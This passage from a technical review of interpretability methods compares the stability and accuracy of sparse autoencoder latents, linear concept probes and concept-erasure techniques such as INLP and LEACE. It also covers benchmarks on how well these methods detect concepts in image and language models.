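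The same may happen in GPT-2, where unstable directions from different runs occupied similar regions of the activation space. This evidence is weaker because the regions were large, with an effective number of dimensions about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable directions. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other causes may explain some unstable latents.

Stability is also a useful check on labels. In a GPT-2 with random weights, SAE latents could still have high-scoring labels, but few of those latents recurred from run to run.

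### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each of the SAE's directions to be a weighted average of real activations. If the activations are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), a direction can be (1, 1), the average of the first two, but not (1, −1).

Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so the researchers first group them into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from these averages:

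D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the cluster centres, each row of W has non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is a correction of limited size.

On DINOv2, the directions of two ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 after the best possible pairing. The relaxed archetypal version reached 0.93, and both explained about 89% of the variance. Part of this stability may come from initialization, because the published code starts each direction at one cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. Stability also doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, since a method could return the same wrong dictionary every time.

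Fel and colleagues therefore ran two tests of accuracy. In the first, they looked for directions that match the weight vectors a classifier uses to compute its class scores. For ResNet-50, the average similarity of the best match was 0.62 for relaxed archetypal SAEs and at most 0.33 for TopK. In the second, they made collages of four objects from a set of 9 to 20 and checked whether each object had its own latent. Accuracy with ResNet-50 was 82% for TopK and 96% for relaxed archetypal SAEs. This improvement is larger than it seems, because always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time, depending on the size of the set.

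The benefit was much smaller in the comparison with CBMs. On CUB with ResNet-50, Rocchi and colleagues found that archetypal and TopK SAEs had the same R², 0.96, and alignment scores of 0.09 and 0.08 respectively. An SAE can therefore become more repeatable without matching human-labeled concepts much better.

### How much CAVs vary

Probe directions can vary as much as SAE directions. The average similarity of 0.40 between support vector machine directions in the FastCAV experiments corresponds to 1.5 units of noise variance for each unit of signal. Unlike variation in SAE directions, this variation shrinks with more data. Under Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N rule, ten times as many random images would reduce the noise variance to 0.15 and raise the similarity to about 1/1.15 = 0.87.

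Logistic regression with a squared penalty has a single best solution, so the examples and the penalty determine the direction. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and the initial weights influence which one training reaches.

Using more random images doesn't remove the dependence on the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs for the same concept, learned from different image collections, had low cosine similarity. The choice of layer also matters. The "dog" direction of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues no longer favoured dog breeds in some late layers. Directions from different layers lie in different activation spaces, so cosine similarity between them is meaningless, and researchers have to compare layers by such effects instead.

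### Error or another valid description?

When no single latent matches a probe for a concept such as "striped", an engineer can train a second probe on the SAE's codes. If the second probe detects stripes in new images as accurately as the original probe, which uses the activations, the SAE has kept the information but spread it across several latents. If it is less accurate, the SAE has lost some of the information the original probe used.

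The lost part may not be the concept itself. A probe for horses, for example, may have relied on a correlated feature such as pasture, which the SAE failed to reconstruct. Similarly, agreement between a probe and a latent doesn't show that either has found the concept, because both can respond to pasture.

Retraining the SAE with several seeds helps an engineer decide how much to rely on a single latent. Roughly half of the GPT-2 latents recurred in nearly every run, so they are unlikely to be accidents of initialisation, although their labels can still be wrong. If a latent does not recur, the engineer can check whether a group of latents in the other runs responds to the same inputs. If so, the group is the better unit to name, and the boundaries between its members depend on the run.

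## Does the classifier use the concepts that are found?

A probe can show that an activation contains a concept, and an SAE latent captures something that helps reconstruct the activation. Neither result usually depends on h, the later layers that make the decision. Testing whether h uses a concept requires changing the activation or the input and measuring the effect on the output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a clear case of a concept that was present in a model but apparently unused. The language model BERT predicts words, which is a form of classification with the whole vocabulary as classes. A linear probe on the activations just before the prediction could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information changed BERT's accuracy only from 94.00% to 94.21%.

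A learned code can also include concepts that the classifier doesn't use. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of "grass", which may help to rebuild the activation for a photograph of a St Bernard even if the classifier recognises the dog without it.

Researchers have several tests of use, and some suit only one of the two routes:

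| Test | Probes | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation by its rebuilding | Only with a whole set of directions | Yes |
| Delete concepts in order of importance, or keep the top few | Only with a whole set of directions | Yes |
| Remove everything linear about a concept | Yes | Only with labels for the concept |
| Edit the concept in the input | Yes | Yes |

### Concepts that merely go with the decision

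In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether common methods report a concept that a classifier can't have learned to use. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on ordinary photographs, then examined it with test images after inserting a microscope lens into some of them, mostly those of melanoma. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share of the importance reported by linear probes rose to as much as 12%. Scores based on concept activation vectors (CAVs) were also too high. If nearly every melanoma picture shows the lens, a probe for the lens can succeed by detecting melanoma.

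Their own method, ICON, divides a layer's variance among all the named concepts and the class labels at once. Where two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the stronger contributor. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variance to the lens in the last two layers. In classifiers trained on data in which the lens appeared on up to 90% of melanomas, its share at the output rose to 43%.

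ICON does not change the network, so its evidence that the classifier uses a concept is indirect. Later layers may not use a part of the activation that varies a lot, as with article length in the fourth section. On artificial images where each concept's true share of the importance was known, ICON assigned about 22% of the importance to the wrong concepts in the penultimate layer, compared with 39% for the best alternative. At the output, ordinary multiple regression did slightly better than ICON.

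### What the reconstruction error can hide

For a code, the natural starting point is completeness: replace the activation by its rebuilding and check whether the decision survives. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that it will. Take the SAE from the third section that rebuilt (1, 0.2) as (1, 0), and suppose h computes the Sports score as

0.5a₁ + 10a₂

The original activation scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, but the rebuilt one scores 0.5. The error makes up only 3.8% of the activation's squared length but accounts for 80% of the score.

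If the only other class, World, has a constant score of 1, the label changes from Sports to World. But if World's constant score is 0.3, the label stays Sports, and recovery accuracy counts this article as a success even though the code explains only a fifth of the Sports score. Comparing the scores as well as the labels is therefore useful.

Bhusal and colleagues point out that the same reconstruction error matters more when the weights in h are larger. No fixed limit on the error would therefore be safe for every classifier.

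When h is linear, the engineer can account for the score exactly. Each latent contributes its amount times the dot product of its direction with the class's weight vector, and the error contributes its dot product with that vector. A complete explanation of the example would list 0.5 for the latent and 2 for the error.

Errors also limit how reliably a code can rank its concepts by effect. *TimeSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to time-series classifiers, gives a guarantee that a code ranks the effects of two changes correctly if the approximation and reconstruction errors are small enough compared with the effects. For example, if each estimated effect can be wrong by up to 0.2, two true effects have to differ by more than 0.4 before their order is certain.

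### Estimating the importance of each concept

Fel and colleagues noticed that scoring concepts by importance is the same problem as scoring pixels or words, with a concept code in place of the input. They could therefore use the full range of attribution methods.

Take the directions from the first section and an article with the code (0.5, 1, 4): a little "sports statistics", some "mentions a company" and a lot of "quotes a speaker". The Sports score rises by 1 for each unit of sports statistics, by 0 for company mentions and by 0.5 for quoted speech, so the total is 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5. The usual estimates give these values:

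| Estimate | What it measures | Statistics | Company | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in score per unit of the concept | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient after adding noise to the code | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| VarGrad | Variance of those gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the amount of the concept | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a zero code, times the amount | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
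| Occlusion | Drop in score when the amount becomes zero | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| RISE | Average score when the concept stays and the others shrink at random | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The methods in the first two rows don't depend on how much of a concept the article contains, so they rank statistics first. TCAV's sensitivity belongs with them. VarGrad is useless here because the gradient of a linear function is constant. The methods in the last four rows all rank quoted speech first, and RISE only halves the contributions and adds a constant. Fel and colleagues' published formula for integrated gradients has an extra factor of one half, which looks like a mistake but wouldn't change the ranking.

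Fel and colleagues prove that for a linear final layer, these four estimates get the best possible result on three tests:

- *Deletion:* set the concepts to zero, starting with the most important, and record how fast the score falls.
- *Insertion:* start from an empty code, add the most important concepts first, and record how fast the score rises.
- *μFidelity:* delete random groups of concepts and correlate each group's total importance with the drop in score.

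Deleting concepts in the order given by the last four rows lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to 0. The gradient's order lowers it more slowly, from 2.5 to 2 and then to 0. The proof works because concepts can't interact in a linear layer. Each one adds the same amount whatever else is present, so deleting the largest contribution first is always best. The correlation in the third test is exactly 1 for all four rows.

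In earlier layers, a concept's effect depends on which other concepts are present, and estimates of that effect can disagree. When Fel and colleagues ran the tests at different depths of ResNet-50, the results were generally better near the output. Even exact contributions, like those in FaCT, can differ from the effect of deleting the concept.

The theorem concerns the score of one class, but the decision depends on the difference between class scores. If quoted speech adds 2 to the Sports score and 3 to the World score, it lowers Sports by 1 relative to World. To explain why the classifier chose Sports over World, the engineer should compute contributions to the difference between the two scores.

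### Deleting concepts or keeping only a few

Deletion tests usually start from the rebuilt activation, which can exaggerate a latent's effect. In the example with the large error, suppose World scores 0.3. The rebuilt activation scores 0.5 for Sports, and deleting its only latent lowers this to 0, so the label changes and the latent appears decisive. If the engineer subtracts the latent from the original activation (1, 0.2), the Sports score falls from 2.5 to 2 and the label stays the same. The second result is the relevant one for the classifier people actually use.

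As the fourth section showed, deleting one latent may also change nothing because others carry enough evidence without it. Keeping only a few concepts can show this redundancy. If a classifier chooses Sports whenever "match results" or "player names" is active, keeping either one alone preserves the label. The flip rates in the ClassifSAE benchmark come from deleting one concept at a time, so they would not reveal such a pair.

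*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) runs both tests with a dictionary shared by several image networks, which in the main experiment are ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. A fixed random projection brings each network's activations to 768 entries, and a single encoder, used for all three networks, turns them into a code of 6,144 latents. A learned gate divides the latents between the shared dictionary and a private one for each network. An additional loss encourages the same image to produce the same shared code in every network.

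For each network, Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on the projected activations, averaged over image positions, to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then replaced each averaged activation with its reconstruction, ranked the latents by their contribution to the correct class's score, and either kept only the top ten or removed them. Keeping only ten shared concepts gave the same prediction as the full dictionary for 62–88% of images, depending on the network. Removing those ten left the prediction unchanged for only 26–48%.

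With 1,000 classes, agreement by chance would be very rare, so a large part of the evidence for a class is concentrated in a few latents. A dictionary of random perpendicular directions did worse on related measures of the change in class score. But if, for example, 75% of a network's images kept their label in one test and 40% in the other, at least 15% must have kept it in both. For those images, the ten concepts were sufficient but not necessary.

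The result is weaker evidence about the original networks. Zhu and Luo compared the ten concepts' predictions with those of the full dictionary, which explained only about 60% of the variance in the activations. The ten concepts could therefore match the dictionary's predictions perfectly and still disagree with predictions from the original activations. The classifiers were also new, trained for this experiment. Because the ranking already uses each latent's contribution to the correct class, the test measures how concentrated the score is, regardless of what the concepts are named.

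### Removing a concept completely

A single probe doesn't divide the whole activation into concepts, but an engineer can use it to remove one. Elazar and colleagues call this *amnesic probing*. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train linear probes to detect the concept.
2. Remove the probes' weight directions from every activation.
3. Train new probes on the result, and repeat until they do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
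4. Pass the activations to the later layers and measure the change in the output.

One study removed six linguistic properties from BERT's final activations and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy before removal was about 94% in every case.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Accuracy without property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
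| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.09) with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to generalize from. The unused phrase boundaries are better evidence, but only for this layer and setting. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

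The large effects are harder to interpret. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything in them. The two-number example from the second section shows why INLP removes so many. The activation there was (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is independent noise, and the best probe had weights along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves both entries equal to n + c/2. The concept can still be partly predicted from them, so INLP trains another probe and removes (1, 1) as well, which leaves (0, 0) and erases n along with c.

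### Erasing with the smallest possible change

*LEACE* (2023) avoids this damage by making the smallest change, in squared distance, that gives the activations with and without the concept the same mean. This erases all linear information about the concept, because a linear classifier can predict the concept with lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the two means differ.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

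r(a) = a − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference of the two means, Σ is the covariance of the activations and μ is their overall mean. The fraction measures the amount of the concept, as a probe does, and LEACE subtracts that amount along δ. In the example, if half of the inputs have the concept, the fraction equals c − 0.5 and δ is (1, 0). LEACE then turns (c + n, n) into (n + 0.5, n), which removes c and preserves n.

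*Mean projection*, a simpler method, also uses δ but sets the activation's entire component along it to zero, giving (0, n). This removes the concept but also the noise in the first entry, which the classifier may have needed.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments with these methods. Each cell shows BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing equally many random directions:

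| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 9% / 5% | 79% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| Part of speech, fine | 15% / 5% | 65% / 94% | 71% / 94% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73% / 90% | 87% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence that the classifier uses the property. With the gentler methods, removing any of the three properties hurt performance more than removing random directions, but the effects were far smaller. Removing grammatical role lowered performance by 7–15 percentage points, compared with 85 under INLP.

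Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% after mean projection of grammatical role, compared with 87% after INLP. Accuracy can exceed the original 94% because retraining itself helps. This supports their view that mean projection and LEACE mostly remove the intended property.

The layer where a concept seems to matter most can depend on the removal method. In *LEACE*'s experiments on BERT, removing part of speech from one layer at a time did the most harm at layer 11, while with INLP the harm was greatest at layer 6. Linear probes detect part of speech best in layers before 11, so removing a concept may not do the most harm in the layer where probes read it best.

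LEACE's guarantee does not cover non-linear layers. In the second section's example with tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the corners of a square, the striped and plain animals have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing, even though the activation determines whether an animal has stripes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased activations with non-linear predictors. If h has several layers, an unchanged output after LEACE could mean that h does not use the concept or that it uses the concept non-linearly.

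### Comparing with edited inputs

The methods so far change an activation. Editing the input gives the classifier a text or image that it could really meet. The *causal concept effect* of changing a concept from one value to another is the average change in the classifier's output when everything else about the situation stays the same:

effect = average of [f(x with the new value) − f(x with the old value)]

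Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a dataset for measuring this. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had people rewrite them to change the verdict on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) while leaving the rest alone, which gave 15,089 texts in total. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

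For a BERT classifier that predicts the stars, changing an aspect from negative to positive had these average effects:

| Aspect | Change in BERT's prediction | Change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The order is the same, but BERT reacts more strongly than people to service and ambiance. A good explanation of BERT should reproduce the first column, even where it differs from human judgement.

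Abraham and colleagues then checked how well several explanation methods predicted the effect of each individual edit. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds a different review that already has the desired verdict on each aspect and takes the difference between the two predictions. TCAV did worse, and so did an adapted ConceptSHAP, which computed contributions for the named aspects instead of learning its own concepts. INLP matched the baseline in predicting the direction of the effects, but not their size. None of the methods learned its concepts without labels, so the comparison does not test autoencoder codes.

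The comparison was not entirely fair, because the baseline was given the change the editors were aiming for and used predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP had neither. TCAV also measures a tiny movement along a direction, so it has no natural scale for a complete change from bad to good food. But the lack of scale doesn't explain TCAV's errors in the direction of effects, which INLP estimated well with no more information.

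Later work uses the edits for training as well as testing. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains explanation methods on the edited reviews or, where nobody has written edits, on pairs of different reviews with suitable labels.

Editing a concept in the input and ablating it in an activation can have different effects, and both results can be correct. Editing the input changes the activations at every layer, including earlier layers that may already have used the concept, while removing a direction from one layer affects only later computation that still uses that direction.

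### Can we trust an ablated activation?

An ablation may produce an activation that the network would never compute, and h's response to it may be a poor guide to how h behaves on normal inputs. For example, principal component analysis can rebuild an activation with negative entries in a layer where real activations have none. Fel and colleagues measured the distance from rebuilt activations to the nearest real ones. For the image classifier EfficientNetV2, the distance was 2.44 with principal components, 1.98 with non-negative factorisation and 1.76 with clustering. Clustering stayed closest because it replaces each activation with the centre of a group of real ones, but it had the largest reconstruction error of the three.

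Setting a usually inactive latent to zero is fairly harmless. But zero is an extreme value for a latent that is active on every input, like the early-layer concepts in FaCT that seem to store the average activation. Replacing the latent's value with its average would be a milder test. LEACE is similarly mild because it leaves the mean activation unchanged.

Correlated concepts are a harder problem. In a dataset where most nurses are women, removing "female" also removes some evidence for "nurse". *LEACE* reports that erasing gender from BERT's activations of short biographies lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, which suggests that it had been using gender. But refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158. One reason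 this can happen is that LEACE equalises the mean activations for women and men across all biographies, so the means for female and male nurses can still differ.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a newer method that erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. This protects evidence for "nurse", but it may also preserve the gender information that the classifier relied on, which is a problem for an engineer testing whether the classifier uses gender.

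Removing random directions is a necessary control, because almost any large change to an activation does some damage, but it is a weak one. Removing 45 random directions out of 768 removes about 6% of the variance on average. The directions for a real concept may hold much more, so removing them could do more damage simply because it removes more of the activation. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to the concept but carry as much variance. For a latent, the engineer could delete other latents that are about equally active.

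### A share of the decision or a test of one concept

If h is linear, a code can divide the whole score into contributions from each latent, the fixed offsets and the error. A single probe might show that sports statistics raise the Sports score, but not how much of the evidence they supply. A set of probes comes closer, and ICON reports how much of a layer's variance the named concepts leave unexplained, but the engineer has to think of the concepts first.

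Labelled examples of a concept allow a stricter test of whether a classifier uses it. For example, to test whether a hiring classifier uses gender, an engineer can use LEACE to remove gender from the activations so that no linear classifier can detect it. Deleting a latent called "female" doesn't guarantee this, because other latents or the reconstruction error may still contain the same information. The engineer can check by training a new probe after the deletion. If the probe still detects gender, an unchanged decision doesn't show that the classifier ignores gender.

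## Which detects a known concept more accurately?

An engineer who wants to flag toxic comments may need only a reliable detector for that one concept, not a full explanation of each decision. In the chess and Othello models described earlier, linear probes detected the state of the board better than SAE latents did. But that comparison put the latents at a disadvantage, because the rule for combining them had no adjustable weights. A fairer test trains one probe on the SAE's code and another on the original activation. Most of these tests use language models, whose activations can serve as input for many yes-or-no tasks.

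### Training a probe on latents

The usual method is *sparse probing*:

1. Compute the codes of labelled examples.
2. For each latent, subtract its average amount in the negative examples from its average in the positive ones, and keep the k latents with the largest absolute differences.
3. Fit a logistic regression on those k amounts, usually with an L1 penalty.

Suppose three latents average 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in sports articles and 0.5, 0.2 and 1.6 in other articles. The absolute differences are 1.5, 0.1 and 1.2, so with k = 2 the probe uses the first and third latents. The third gets a negative weight because it is weaker in sports articles. Ranking by absolute difference favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 51 in one group and 49 in the other would rank first, even if its values in the two groups overlap almost completely.

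The SAE computes the code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. But the code could still make a concept easier to detect with a linear probe. A probe on 16 latents has far fewer weights to fit than one on the 3,584 entries of an activation in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. The encoder is also non-linear, so a linear probe on the code could detect some concepts that a linear probe on the activation can't. In the second section's example, with tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the corners of a square, no linear probe on the activations could detect stripes. If an SAE had one latent per animal, a linear probe could detect stripes by adding the tiger and zebra latents.

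Researchers usually compare probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two sports articles score 5 and 2 and two other articles score 3 and 1, the sports article scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no text datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether an athlete plays basketball. The probes used the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs had between 16,000 and one million latents, and a probe could use 16 or 128 of them.

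Five methods worked directly on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

With so many methods, some will do well on a given test set by luck, so the researchers chose the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data and recorded only that method's test AUC. They did this once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.91, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89. The researchers would then choose the SAE probe, and the recorded test AUC would fall from 0.91 to 0.89.

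With plenty of balanced data, the rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that offering several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will do well on validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse than the baselines on average in a direct comparison. The researchers picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have helped the baselines a little. They got similar results with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a different family of SAEs.

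SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. The sparser codes, which should be easier to interpret, were therefore worse for detection.

### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, even though a probe on a few meaningful latents should have its biggest advantage when labels are scarce or unreliable. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this made the validation data unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in that test. The selection rule often chose SAE probes when there were very few examples, but mainly because most methods had perfect validation scores and the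 researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

When positive examples are rare, adding negative ones may help more than changing the type of probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, to detect spam from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. The gain disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples, and it did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages.

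Kantamneni and colleagues then tested what happens when the inputs change after training, using eight datasets with changes such as translation into another language. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French text was only 0.64. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", does not indicate this limit.

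The researchers also tried to improve the SAE probes by removing latents whose labels looked irrelevant. A language model ranked the eight latents in each probe by relevance, and they kept only the highest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks but did not help in a third. In the "living room" task, the lowest-ranked latent, whose label was about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on French text (0.65).

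### One token or the whole text

A toxic phrase can appear anywhere in a comment, so a probe that uses only the last token may miss it. *Max-pooling* addresses this by taking each latent's largest amount across all tokens. It works badly on raw activations, as shown by the dictionary from the third section, which had directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 4), max-pooling gives (3, 4), which is five units of the third direction, even though neither token contained that concept. Max-pooling their codes, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), gives (3, 4, 0), which correctly records only the first two concepts.

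A better way to pool raw activations is to learn which tokens matter. An attention-pooled probe has two weight vectors, q and v, and computes

score = p₁(v · a₁) + p₂(v · a₂) + … + p_n(v · a_n)

Here a_t is the activation of token t. The weights p_t are positive, sum to 1 and grow with q · a_t. Training therefore adjusts q to weight the relevant tokens and v to detect the concept in their activations.

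Kantamneni and colleagues found that the share of datasets on which SAE probes won depended heavily on how each side handled the tokens:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

So most of the apparent gain in the second row came from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that used a single token. The numbers of wins are small, though. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets for the pooling tests, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 better than any whole numbers of wins out of 60.

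### Studies that favour latents

The early report most favourable to SAE latents came from Anthropic in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained detectors for harmful questions about biological weapons. Max-pooled latents did slightly better than raw activations on synthetic questions and slightly worse on questions written by people. The largest gap was on a test set translated into several languages and encodings, where latents reached an AUC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. The researchers presented the work as preliminary. It covers only one task, the SAE's training data included extra biology text, and the pooled baseline used the maximum of each raw entry, which Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly.

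Bricken and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the latents. They suspect the L1 penalty is responsible but did not test this. In the third section's example, the penalty made the SAE use 1.8 units of a direction when 2 were present. The missing 0.2 units remained in the error, where a probe could still detect the concept.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used the whole code instead of a few latents. They summed each latent's amounts over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted a logistic regression. On tasks such as detecting toxic text in five languages, this gave F1 scores above 0.8, better than word counts or a probe on the last token's activations. However, the codes again covered the whole text, while the activation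 probe used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the pooled amounts with 0s and 1s, their SAE probes got worse.

Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that the studies also used different latents, classifiers and baselines, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested detectors of harassment, violence, false answers and sentiment on GPT-4o activations. Probes on SAE codes max-pooled across tokens generally did better than probes on the last token's raw activations. The SAE probes did worse on sentiment when training data was scarce, probably because the last token already summarises a review's sentiment and the other tokens mostly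 add noise.

A simpler method, the *prompted probe*, generally needed the least training data. The researchers added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the last token after the question. With plenty of data, the prompted probe was about as good as an SAE probe. It requires running the model on the question as well as the text.

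The prompted probes also generalized better to new kinds of input. SAE probes trained on English did worse on other languages than ordinary probes with similar accuracy on English. This fits the failure of the "living room" latent but conflicts with Anthropic's multilingual result, so an engineer can't assume that latents make a detector work across languages. Tillman and Mossing tried two ways of pooling raw activations, but not attention pooling, so their baseline may still have been too weak.

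### Results with newer SAEs

Better SAEs could in principle close the gap, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, they found only a slight improvement over time, which was not statistically significant.

*SAEBench*, mentioned earlier for its absorption test, now includes the 113 datasets. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the test using them was the most reliable of the benchmark's overall quality tests. When the same SAE was scored with different random seeds, probes on a single latent had an average accuracy of 76.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for the older version with five datasets. But even the larger test could barely distinguish SAEs of the same type with slightly different settings. With 16 latents per probe, a different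 setting scored best for each of three training seeds. A small gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE is better.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared linear probes and SAEs on artificial data, where the labels are the true directions from which the researchers built the activations. A low SAE score on this data therefore can't be blamed on a human label, such as "front-page headline", that matches no concept in the network. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common directions had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. That SAE used a newer design called Matryoshka, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on their own. The linear probes had exact labels for a very large sample, so the test shows how much less accurate SAEs are when labels are plentiful, but not which method is better with ten examples.

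*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses another baseline, individual neurons. It compares them with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. On the same 113 tasks, the best single neuron had a higher average AUC than the best single transcoder latent in all eight language models, by 0.011 to 0.071. Transcoder latents were better at detecting specific two-word phrases. The result doesn't transfer directly to SAEs, but it shows that a learned dictionary doesn't always detect concepts better than the network's own neurons.

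(*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark often cited against SAEs, found that simple baselines beat them at steering a model's output, which is a different task from detection.)

### Very large activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan identified a fault in how researchers evaluate SAEs. Some language models produce huge values in a few entries of the activation, mostly at a few tokens. As a result, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers Delisle and Tan studied lies along a single direction.

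When most of the variance in a model's activations lies along one direction, the percentage of total variance explained can make a sparse autoencoder (SAE) look much better than it is. If 99% of the variance lies along that direction, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining 1% leaves only 0.33% of the total unexplained. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

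The dominant direction also distorts rankings of latents by their effect on the output. Each training run can build that direction from a different set of latents, and removing one can have a large effect on the output because the others no longer cancel out. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan solve this by removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction.

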